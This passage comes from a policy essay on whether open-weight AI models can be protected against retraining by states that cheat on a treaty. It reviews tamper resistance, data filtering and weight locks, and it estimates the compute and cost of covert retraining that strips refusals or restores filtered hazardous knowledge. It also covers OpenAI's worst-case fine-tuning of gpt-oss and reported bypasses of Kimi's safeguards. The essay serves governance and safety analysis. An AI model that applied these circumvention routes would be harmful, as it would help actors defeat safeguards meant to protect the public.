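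However, a state can avoid much of this risk by using more chips. With 1,000 hidden chips instead of 16, the 131-day run would take about two days, although the larger cluster may be easier to find. And if the retrained model is for a weapons programme, the programme's laboratories, staff and suppliers could give it away whether or not the base model was protected, so a few more months of computing may add little to the risk of exposure.

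People are more likely than chips to expose a cheating state. The MIRI draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research ban, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less skill, so the pool of suspects is larger and harder to watch. A defence that nobody had yet broken could shrink that pool by forcing the state to use experts, at least until AI agents can do the work.

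Collecting data is unlikely to expose a cheating state. A government can gather scientific papers through its universities without attracting attention, and it may have unpublished results from its own laboratories. A state that lacks data or experts for the skill it wants would have more trouble, and might have to run experiments or recruit scientists abroad, which intelligence services watch for.

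These signs help only if someone can act on them. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready for use. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only broad totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, would not be enough to catch covert development. Both points weaken the case for pushing retraining above a FLOP threshold, because crossing the threshold makes retraining illegal but other states still have to detect it.

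### What a delay is worth

In arms control, breakout time is how long a state needs to get what it wants once it decides to break the rules. Other parties can use that time to investigate, negotiate or prepare a defence. If retraining took a hundred times as much computation, breakout time for a state with 16 chips would grow from a day or so to more than four months. A state with 1,000 chips would need only about two more days, which is too little time for governments to agree on a response.

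One way to judge whether the delay is long enough is to compare it with the inspection schedule. Scher and colleagues propose that states update their registers of large clusters at least every 90 days. A state that diverted 100 chips from a declared site just after an update could finish the 21-day run in the table and return the chips before the next update, unless an inspector noticed. For the run to take longer than 90 days, the model would have to withstand over 400 times as much retraining as in the tested attack.

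*Introducing Plan A* is more reassuring. It estimates that a covert project trying to reach superintelligence with the untraced chips, a small share of the world's total, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a state has far less to do if it wants only one dangerous skill and starts from a model that already has most of the background knowledge.

According to the forum essay, the main value of protection is delay, which gives others time to develop defensive measures. Delay helps most when others can finish a specific defence in time, such as a vaccine or better screening of DNA orders. It helps less if the state has already stored the protected model and can wait for better ways to break the protection.

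### Weaker states and private groups

The added cost could stop a small group, even if a major power would ignore it. At $5 per chip-hour, the tested attack on a dense trillion-weight model would cost about $2,500 in rented chips, and an attack needing a hundred times as much computing would cost $250,000. Renting chips for the larger attack would also risk exposure under a treaty, because the run would exceed the reporting threshold in a data centre open to inspection. If the group used a single H100 of its own, the tested attack would take three weeks and the larger attack nearly six years, even if the model fitted in memory.

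Besides money, such groups may lack the unpublished data and the people who can tell whether a model's answers are correct. But the forum essay points out that a $10,000 bill for retraining might not deter a group able to pay for laboratory work on a weapon. The cost of computation may mostly deter groups that could not have built the weapon anyway.

Weaker states fall in between. Many have competent biologists and engineers but few advanced chips, and a treaty's controls on chip sales would make it hard for them to get more. Retraining costs would be a real constraint for these states if developers could make protection much stronger than it is now. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. The MIRI draft relies most on these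 two states for enforcement, so the condition would least constrain the states whose cheating would most damage the treaty.

A successful break by a stronger actor can also end the protection against weaker ones. The retraining has to be done only once, because the result is a file that anyone can copy. A state might keep its retrained model secret, but it could also give it to an ally or lose it to a thief. After that, even a group with no chips to spare for training would need only enough to run the model.

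## Whether protection against named harms covers what a state would train for

The extra work needed to overcome these protections matters only if the state wants an ability that the developer tried to block. Filtering, TAR and SEAM all start from a list of harms, such as help with pathogens, and from data that represents them. A cheating state may instead want a model that reasons better, writes better code, speeds up its AI research or helps plan a military campaign. Developers can't remove those abilities from a model meant to be useful.

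Based on the evidence so far, the table gives the likely effect of each type of protection on three hypothetical covert projects, each starting from an open model.

| Covert project | Data filtering | Training against a named harm (TAR, SEAM) | Lock against all fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring filtered biological knowledge | Delays it | Adds little | Delays it |
| Strengthening hacking skills | Adds little | Adds little | Delays it |
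| Adding long-form reasoning to an older model | No effect | No effect | Delays it, unless the state leaves the weights alone |

### Restoring filtered biological knowledge

Narrow protection, meaning protection against named harms, suits this project best. Clever prompting can't bring out facts the model never learned, so the state has to gather the text, run the training and check that the answers are right. The developer can also add refusals. Rathi and Radford found that they could still train a token-filtered model to respond as they wished to questions on the removed subject.

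The filter has to remove more than the material on the harm itself, though. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can give durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes only a niche scientific topic. A developer worried about one family of viruses might therefore have to remove much of virology from the training data.

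### Strengthening hacking skills

A state that wants a model to break into computers can begin by making it better at programming. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model became able to find and exploit software flaws through general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning, without being explicitly trained to do so.

Anthropic measured the change on about a thousand open-source projects. It ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, caused many minor crashes but reached tier 3 only once each. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

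Mythos Preview is a closed model from a company with enormous computing power, so a small covert run on an open model might achieve much less. The more worrying point for a treaty is that such a run could train on ordinary code and general reasoning problems, which would pass any filter for hacking material.

TAR has the same gap. It is meant to resist training on hacking texts, but Tamirisa et al. want users to be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, and teaching it to find and repair bugs is a harmless purpose. A defence that resisted such training would also stop companies from teaching the model to maintain their software.

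### Adding long-form reasoning to an older model

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In early 2025 an online commentator argued that anyone could now turn Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on about a thousand examples from a dataset called s1. This had not been possible at release. If the commentator is right, a safety test at that time would have missed an ability that outsiders could add seven months later with little training.

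The original experiment supports a weaker claim. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rather than Llama. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion weights that had already been through post-training. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that need not be declared under the MIRI draft. Fine-tuning raised the number of problems the model solved on AIME, a 2024 mathematics contest, from 8 to 15 out of 30. The model solved 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" to its working to stop it from finishing too early.

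The choice of examples mattered. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, had a Google reasoning model answer them, and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. When trained on a random 1,000 instead, the model solved only 11 problems. Training on the full set raised that to 16 but took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for the chosen 1,000. Only about 54% of the chosen solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pre-training and that the examples only activated that ability. The many wrong solutions fit that explanation, since the model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from them.

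Another developer later turned Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model, using far more data. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on 56 billion tokens from about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of which contained reasoning. The next table compares the Hermes 4 runs with the s1 run. The FLOP figures are estimates. For Hermes 4 they are calculated from the numbers of weights and tokens, and for s1 from chip time at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft.

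| Starting model | Examples | Training FLOP | AIME 2024 without added reasoning (%) | AIME 2024 with it (%) | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1) | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 26.7 | 50.0 | None |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Hermes 4) | 5 million | 2.4 × 10^22 | 9.5 | 73.5 | Report and approval |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Hermes 4) | 5 million | 1.4 × 10^23 | 11.4 | 81.9 | Ban |

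For Hermes 4, the lower score comes from the finished model with its reasoning switched off, so it is only a rough guide to what the original Llama could do. Teknium and colleagues also wanted better writing, coding and instruction following, and a state that cared only about reasoning could probably manage with less. But their result doesn't confirm that a thousand examples would be enough for Llama. If the s1 recipe worked on Llama, and compute grew in proportion to the number of weights, the run would take about five and a half hours on 16 H100s, ignoring memory limits.

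The largest Hermes run would have broken the MIRI draft's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A cap on computing power can therefore catch a thorough conversion of a very large model, at least if inspectors detect it, while filtering and TAR would not affect it. The run took 71,616 chip-hours on B200s, a newer Nvidia chip more than twice as fast as the H100. A state with 1,000 hidden H100s would need roughly a week for the same run.

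### Drawing out ability without changing the weights

Some newer methods need no training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced base models to begin every answer with a particular opening. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the best opening was a full stop and line breaks followed by the word "Okay". This raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. On the larger Qwen3-14B, a different opening raised the score from 72% to 87%.

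Finding the opening was also easy. Wang, Dravid and colleagues listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to use, sampled repeated answers to 30 problems with each one, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. They didn't need to know the correct answers. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making the model start its answers with openings like these.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes another method, which uses more computing power to choose among the base model's possible outputs. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kind of task used in that training and sometimes outperformed it on other kinds. Preventing fine-tuning cannot stop either method, because the state only has to run the model.

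These methods probably work best on recent models. Olmo's developers included worked reasoning late in its training, and 83% of those examples began with "Okay". When Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and trained again, starting an answer with "Chicken" raised the MATH-500 score from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also removed the effect of "Okay" by pairing it with questions in the training data. A developer could do the same to block a particular opening, but would have to guess which other openings a state might find. An older model such as Llama 3.1 may have been trained on too little written reasoning for an opening word to help as much.

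There is also good evidence that methods that use little compute cannot add an ability the base model lacks. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested open models with up to 8 billion weights on problems slightly too hard for their base versions. Post-training mostly refined abilities the models already had. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when pre-training leaves basic retrieval and reasoning skills weak, a short post-training stage does not repair them. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only when it lasted about as long as pre-training. However, according to the paper, prolonged reinforcement learning can sometimes extend a model's reasoning.

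A treaty might therefore rely on a training cap to stop a state from building new general abilities into a weak model. The harder case is a strong base model whose abilities nobody has yet learned to bring out. The commentator proposed judging open models by their training compute and by how well they predict text, because those measures better indicate what later methods could achieve. A developer who withholds a model on those grounds is no longer protecting against a named harm.

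### What protection costs legitimate users

Even narrow protection can make a model worse at unrelated work. TAR lowered general knowledge scores, and the version that protects refusals lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Developers can give up some protection to keep more of a model's usefulness. When Tamirisa et al. gave tamper resistance a quarter of its usual weight in training, the biosecurity model's general knowledge score rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, but its score on hazardous knowledge after attacks also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

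In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that better settings reduced the losses from protection. Booster cut the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14 at its default settings and by 0.08 after a search for better ones. For a version of TAR on the Llama-3-8B base model, the loss similarly fell from 0.13 to 0.07. These are still large losses for models that score around 0.4 without protection. They may extend well beyond exam questions, because when tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by at least as much.

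Harmless fine-tuning fared better in the one test that Tamirisa et al. ran. They trained two TAR models on economics texts:

| TAR model | Economics score, before and after (%) | Hazardous knowledge, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7 → 64.7 | 28.1 → 30.1 |
| Chemical security | 58.6 → 62.8 | 28.4 → 27.5 |

Both models learned, and the protection held. It is hard to say how much TAR slowed their learning without the same training on an unprotected model. TamperBench also includes harmless fine-tuning, but Hossain and colleagues used it to test whether refusals survive, not how well a protected model learns.

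Economics is also an easy case because it is far from biology. Tamirisa et al. warn that users must keep hazardous material out of their own training data or the model may perform poorly. A bank can easily do that, but a vaccine laboratory may need to train on the papers that make the model fail. A filtered model would at least let the laboratory add the missing knowledge, but it would also let a state do so.

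### The dilemma between narrow and broad protection

If a protected model can still learn economics, it can probably also learn to program or reason better. Preventing this would mean blocking fine-tuning in general, which would remove one of the main reasons to publish weights. Companies and researchers fine-tune open models for their own languages, documents and products, and Casper and colleagues list this freedom among the benefits of open release.

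Researchers have nevertheless begun to build broad locks. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way to rewrite a model so that running it still takes little compute but each training step takes a lot. Fine-tuning the locked model to its best result took 4.8 times as many tokens as fine-tuning an unprotected model to the same level, and the locked model never matched the unprotected model's best result. The second finding is more useful for a treaty, because a 4.8-fold increase in tokens would lengthen the 26-minute s1 run to only about two hours, before counting the slower steps.

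*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) tries to avoid the dilemma by letting only approved users fine-tune the model. Early in pre-training, the developer secretly selects a subset of the weights and from then on trains only those. The published model contains all the weights but no record of which ones the developer selected. Training becomes unstable when someone fine-tunes the whole model, but a user who has the secret list of selected weights can train it normally.

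This could work for a company that wants to sell permission to adapt its model. In a treaty, the secret would be a weak point, because a cheating state could order a developer on its own territory to hand over the list, or steal it from a foreign developer. Ordinary users would have to ask the developer for permission to adapt the model, much as they do with a closed model.

A state may also be able to copy a protected model's abilities into another model without removing the protection. It would collect the protected model's answers and train an unprotected model on them, a process called distillation. The s1 run used the same technique on Google's closed model. Rosati and colleagues do not try to defend against attackers who can afford distillation or training from scratch, and a state could often afford one or the other.

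### A treaty limited to weapons of mass destruction

Supporters of the condition could reply that a treaty need not stop every kind of improvement. If states agreed only to keep open models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, adding reasoning or programming skill would be legal, and narrow protection would cover the abilities the treaty forbids. Most users would lose little, since few need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

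This reply is strongest for biological weapons, where much of the danger comes from knowing particular facts. The Hermes 4 results give it some indirect support. Switching on reasoning raised the largest model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 39.4% to 70.6%, but raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, only from 22.1% to 25.8%. Better reasoning helps a model use what it knows but does much less to supply facts it never learned.

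But a state can supply those facts itself. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested answered biology questions well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Given a whole library of papers, a model with stronger reasoning could presumably do more, such as plan experiments and work out why one had failed. The state would then have used a legal improvement to get around a protection that still worked as designed. A release test could check for this by giving examiners a version of the model with stronger reasoning and access to the missing papers.

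The reply is weaker for other weapons. Much of the work on a nuclear or chemical weapon is ordinary engineering, simulation and chemistry, which a filter can't remove without ruining the model for industry. Cyberattacks raise the same problem if the treaty covers them. The reply does not help an agreement like MIRI's, whose purpose is to prevent superintelligence. A state breaking that agreement would want better reasoning and AI research abilities, which narrow protection does not restrict.

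## Certifying models before release, and the unprotected copies that remain

Even a treaty limited to weapons of mass destruction would need someone to decide, before each release, whether a model's protection is good enough. A treaty body could run useful tests, and rival states could check many of the results. But a pass would mean only that certain attackers had failed to break the protection. It also wouldn't affect the unprotected models a state can already get.

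### Both sides can test the same weights

In The Wire China in June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Researchers in either country can download the same weights and check them against a standard. With a closed model, one government has to trust the other or build special inspection infrastructure.

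Loke and Casper do not propose the release condition. They suggest starting with a technical working group, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps to agreed red lines. The US and China already do some of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests open models, including DeepSeek's, and a think tank tied to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

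Their argument applies best after publication. Before that, only the developer has the weights, so the release condition would require giving inspectors early access. A developer should find this easier to accept than inspection of a closed model, because it plans to publish the weights anyway and would mainly risk losing a few months' lead. After publication, anyone could compute the hash of the weights file, a short digital fingerprint, and confirm that it matches the hash of the file the inspectors tested.

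Rivalry could still distort the tests. Loke and Casper warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards against rivals, for example by unfairly failing their models. A state could also gain by passing a model that should fail. If its testers found an easy way to break the protection, they could keep quiet, let the developer publish the model and use the method in secret. The treaty body would therefore also need independent testers, ideally rewarded for each successful attack.

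### What failed attacks can prove

The circumvention cost is the cost of the cheapest attack that works. If testers restore a blocked ability for $200, the circumvention cost is at most $200. Failed attacks don't establish a minimum, because a cheaper method that nobody has tried may work. Casper and colleagues list several kinds of tampering that researchers have not yet tested against tamper-resistant models, including deleting some of the weights, merging two models and storing the weights at lower precision.

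Repeating one kind of attack with different settings does provide some statistical evidence. Suppose the testers and a cheating state each choose their settings at random from the same range. If the testers make n runs and all fail, then at 95% confidence they can rule out only success rates so high that at least one of n runs would almost certainly have worked. For a state that makes m runs, the highest chance of success they cannot rule out is

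1 − 0.05^(m/n)

The table applies this to a state that makes 40 runs, the number in each TamperBench search.

| Failed test runs | Chance of success that the tests cannot rule out (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 95 |
| 120 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 4,000 | 3 |

Testers therefore have to try much harder than the attacker they are worried about. Even 4,000 failed attacks would be no evidence that the model can resist a different kind of attack, which might work the first time.

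### A specimen certificate

A certificate should therefore specify what the testers tried. The example below is for a model with a trillion weights, and its figures are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One file, identified by its hash |
| Blocked ability | Weapons-related virology, compared with an agreed harmless model at every checkpoint where the attacked model is still useful |
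| Budget | Up to 10^22 FLOP in one training run |
| Attackers | Three expert teams, one from each of two rival states and one independent, with full details of the protection and any documents the developer filtered out |
| Test period | Six months, with at least 40 full-length runs per team |
| Safety margin | Tenfold, so the protection must withstand runs of 10^23 FLOP |
| Validity | Two years |
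| Exclusions | Distillation, and any kind of attack missing from an attached list |

The budget matches the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, above which secret retraining would itself be a violation. At the speed assumed in that draft, 40 full-length runs would take about 47 days on 1,000 H100s. At $5 per chip-hour, they would cost $5.6 million per team. A company that trains leading models could afford this, but a university probably couldn't.

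The tests might violate the treaty. If 40 runs of 10^23 FLOP count as one search over training settings, their total is four times the MIRI draft's absolute limit. The treaty would have to exempt the testers and require close monitoring of them, because a successful test would leave them with a dangerous model.

The certificate lasts only two years because algorithms improving threefold a year could use up its tenfold margin in that time. At that pace, a five-year certificate would need a 243-fold margin, and each test run would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Even then, extra computation is only a rough substitute for methods nobody has invented yet.

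Suppose that a year after release, a researcher restores the blocked ability with 10^20 FLOP, which takes less than two hours on 16 H100s. The treaty body could withdraw the certificate, suspend other releases that rely on the same protection and ask websites to remove the file. Tech Policy Press argues that a government ban can reach the platforms that host open models and the cloud companies that run them. Such a ban would keep the model from most businesses and some private groups, but a state that had already downloaded it could keep using it. The two-year limit on certificates would also leave existing copies usable, so it would restrict new downloads at most.

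### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Developers currently do much less than this. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025), whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also examined ten developers' documentation for popular 2025 models. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some may have done more than they reported.

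*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could be a well-funded group or a weaker state, but not a major power. At $5 per chip-hour, a million dollars would buy about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times as much as the longest run in the specimen certificate.

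The team trained gpt-oss using reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own training software. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. To teach it to troubleshoot experiments, they had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

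The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Its hacking scores barely changed, and it failed all five simulated network attacks when it had no hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

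OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below its threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The model passed because its abilities were limited, not because a safeguard had held, so the result gives no reason to release a more capable model.

OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well as the released version. This comparison makes sense for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much. A treaty would therefore need a fixed limit rather than a comparison with existing models.

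The tests were less informative about data filtering. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. After both had been trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology, so the filtering seems to have made little difference. The team did not try training gpt-oss on the removed documents, which they acknowledge might have made it more dangerous. Certification should include that attack, because a state would probably try it.

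Outside experts had a limited role. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), two research organisations, METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. SecureBio also helped run biology tests on the retrained model. A treaty body would need more power than these reviewers had, including the right to design its own attacks and to block a release.

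Government reviews do not fill this gap in the United States. The voluntary federal safety review apparently excluded open-weight models as of August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Checking what a model was trained on

Failed attacks cannot prove that a model is safe, so inspectors would also want evidence about how the developer made it. A model trained on filtered data and one with suppressed knowledge can give similar answers, and the weights contain no list of the documents used in training.

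Inspectors can partly check whether a developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data by testing the weights. They could fine-tune the model on unrelated text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia, and see whether hazardous knowledge returns. Any knowledge that returns must have been learned earlier. If none does, the developer may have filtered the data properly or found a better way to hide the knowledge.

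To confirm the filtering, inspectors need the training data and proof that the developer used that data and nothing else. They could search the data with their own filter, perhaps inside the developer's offices, and this would take little computation. A developer may resist, though, because it probably never planned to publish the data, unlike the weights.

Proving that the developer used nothing else is harder. Baker and colleagues discuss rerunning parts of a training run to see whether they give the declared result, but regard detecting data or code designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. The hidden data could also be tiny. The hazardous documents in the Deep Ignorance attack make up only 0.03% of the text used to train each model. If a developer added them in one short stretch of training, inspectors who reran a random 1% of the run would have about a 1% chance of hitting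 that stretch. Measuring the total computation would not reveal such a small addition either.

In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that its training data excluded certain material, without revealing the rest of the data. Casper and colleagues report that such proofs currently take far too much computation for large training runs. Until that changes, a certificate for a filtered model would depend partly on the developer's records and the honesty of its staff.

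### California's attempt to cover modified models

A treaty could also hold developers responsible for what others do to their models. California's legislature passed a bill along these lines, SB 1047, in 2024, but it never became law. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. According to AGORA's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to explain how their safety tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. They could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a "covered model derivative", would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm.

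Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. This compute threshold is 300 times the one at which the MIRI draft bans post-training, so the original developer would have remained responsible for quite extensive changes by others. However, the bill seems to count a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This may be a drafting error, since it would exclude the cheap retraining that a release condition is mainly meant to address. The duty to test for modifications had no minimum cost.

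Treaty drafters could borrow the testing duty, but they would have to change much of the rest:

- SB 1047 required "reasonable care" and set no measurable level of tamper resistance.
- It would not have applied to a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which took one twenty-fifth of the necessary computation.
- Its duty to be able to shut models down extended only to copies that the developer controlled.
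- It defined developers as private persons and organisations, so a government laboratory would have been exempt.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large and expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting (Newsom, 2024). He did not mention the rules on modified copies in his veto message, so the veto is little evidence of whether such rules are politically acceptable. A year later he signed SB 53, a transparency law by the same senator (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025).

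### The developer's own unprotected copy

Even a sound certificate applies only to the published file. TAR, SEAM and SpecDef all add protection to a finished model, and the developer still has the unprotected original. The developer's government could demand or steal a copy of it and would have no protection to circumvent. Filtering the training data from the start avoids this, because no unfiltered version exists unless someone pays for a second full training run. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a published finding.

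| Protection | What the developer still has | How its government could get an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| Added to a finished model | The original model | Copy a file |
| Removable module | The full model | Copy a file |
| Filtering from the start | Perhaps the removed documents | Retrain the filtered model, or train a new one |

OpenAI says that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours. Repeating that run would cost about $10 million at $5 per chip-hour. It would take about three months on 1,000 hidden H100s, or 15 years on 16 of them.

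But the government may not need a second run. A developer that filters its data has in effect collected the most dangerous documents, and its government could use them to retrain the filtered model. Because gpt-oss uses only about 5 billion weights per token, a run as long as the largest attack on the Deep Ignorance models would take about ten minutes on 16 H100s, ignoring memory limits. Nobody has shown that such a run would be enough for gpt-oss. Filtering therefore leaves the developer's government in roughly the same position as a foreign one, but with better documents to start from.

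A treaty could order developers to delete their unprotected originals, but inspectors could not confirm that every copy was gone. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, is 61 gibibytes and fits on an ordinary memory stick. The treaty could instead require developers to filter the most dangerous subjects out of training data from the start, and accept protection added later only as an extra layer. Most existing models could then not be certified, because their developers cannot go back and filter the data.

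Testing also creates unprotected copies. OpenAI made more dangerous versions of gpt-oss while testing it and did not release them. A treaty body would produce such models routinely and would have to keep them secure or destroy them.

### Older releases and models from outside the treaty

A cheating state can also choose a different model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, October 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would almost certainly be the strongest open-weight model once Moonshot published its weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. The model had overtaken DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro on a widely used index of AI ability.

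Moonshot did take some precautions. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits as unusually frank. Moonshot also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found those refusals easy to get around.

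Reducing an ability does not make a model tamper-resistant, and a state might not even need to retrain K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, and differs mainly in its post-training. This suggests that Moonshot reduced the ability during post-training, in which case Kimi K3 never underwent that reduction. A state could train Kimi K3 on its own hacking data, and a certificate for K3.1 Pro would not prevent this, however well protected K3.1 Pro was.

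Companies in countries outside the treaty could also keep publishing unprotected models. Most of the popular developers that Casper and colleagues examined are in the United States and China, but the list also includes South Korea's LG. Tech Policy Press suggests allowing models, open or closed, into the American market only if they comply with American safety rules. Treaty members could jointly set the same kind of condition, which would give foreign companies a commercial reason to seek certificates. But market restrictions would not stop a state from downloading a model that its own companies are barred from selling or using.

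The treaty body should test the best unprotected model alongside each model submitted for a certificate, using the same data and computing budget for both. If the unprotected model reaches the forbidden ability within that budget, certifying the new one adds little protection against a state. The comparison would also show how much stronger new models have to become before their protection matters.

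## Alternatives to the condition: bans, training caps and unrestricted release

Certifying models would take months and cost millions of dollars, and a pass would prove little about what a major power could do. Treaty drafters might therefore prefer to ban new open-weight models, cap retraining, vary the rules with a model's risk, or let developers release models without restriction.

### A ban on new open-weight models

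*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes a ban in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. After 2030, the two governments would stop big companies from producing new open-weight models, but nobody would track down copies of existing models or search people's computers.

Alexander's account gives no capability threshold. The group comes closest to giving one in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), which says that keeping weights secure will probably become necessary once AI systems match top human experts in general ability.

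The group rejects open weights because of the same problem that the release condition addresses. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues that a covert project could abuse open weights more easily than published research, because training a finished model to stop refusing takes far less computing power than training a new one.

In exchange for the ban, companies would have to publish nearly all their research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants them to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Other companies could then train comparable models. According to Alexander, the group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Outside researchers could also buy computing time in the data centres that train new models, and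 could experiment on unfinished versions.

Alexander adds that open models might disappear anyway. The most recent ones cost over $100 million to train, and companies may not give models away if the price reaches $10 billion. He also points out that a government can demand new safeguards for a model on a company's servers, but not once the company has published the weights. The US government demanded such safeguards when it temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism.

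A ban is stronger than the release condition against a cheating state because it doesn't depend on a model's tamper resistance. Plan A also deals with the developer's own unprotected copy, which a certificate leaves in place. Weights would stay in data centres that both American and Chinese auditors watch, so a government would have trouble taking them even from a company on its own territory. This assumes that security can stop other states from stealing the weights, which the group lists as a basic requirement.

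However, the published research would help cheats. The group very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred arrangement, compared with 14% under the most secretive one it considers. It accepts the higher leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that newly published techniques might make existing open models dangerous. If such techniques made post-training three times as efficient each year for three years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP does today, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for post-training. Plan A would slow algorithmic research, so the real gain should be smaller. But neither the ban nor the release condition applies to models already public, and better techniques would make those models more useful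 to a cheating state.

### Privacy, power and the case against the ban

The ban's critics object mainly to surveillance. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer shares no records with anyone, and a mid-sized company can do the same on its own servers. Under Plan A, people could use new models only in monitored data centres. Providers could promise to store no records, but only for models behind the frontier. One critic reads the plan as capping use under that promise at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion for use without it.

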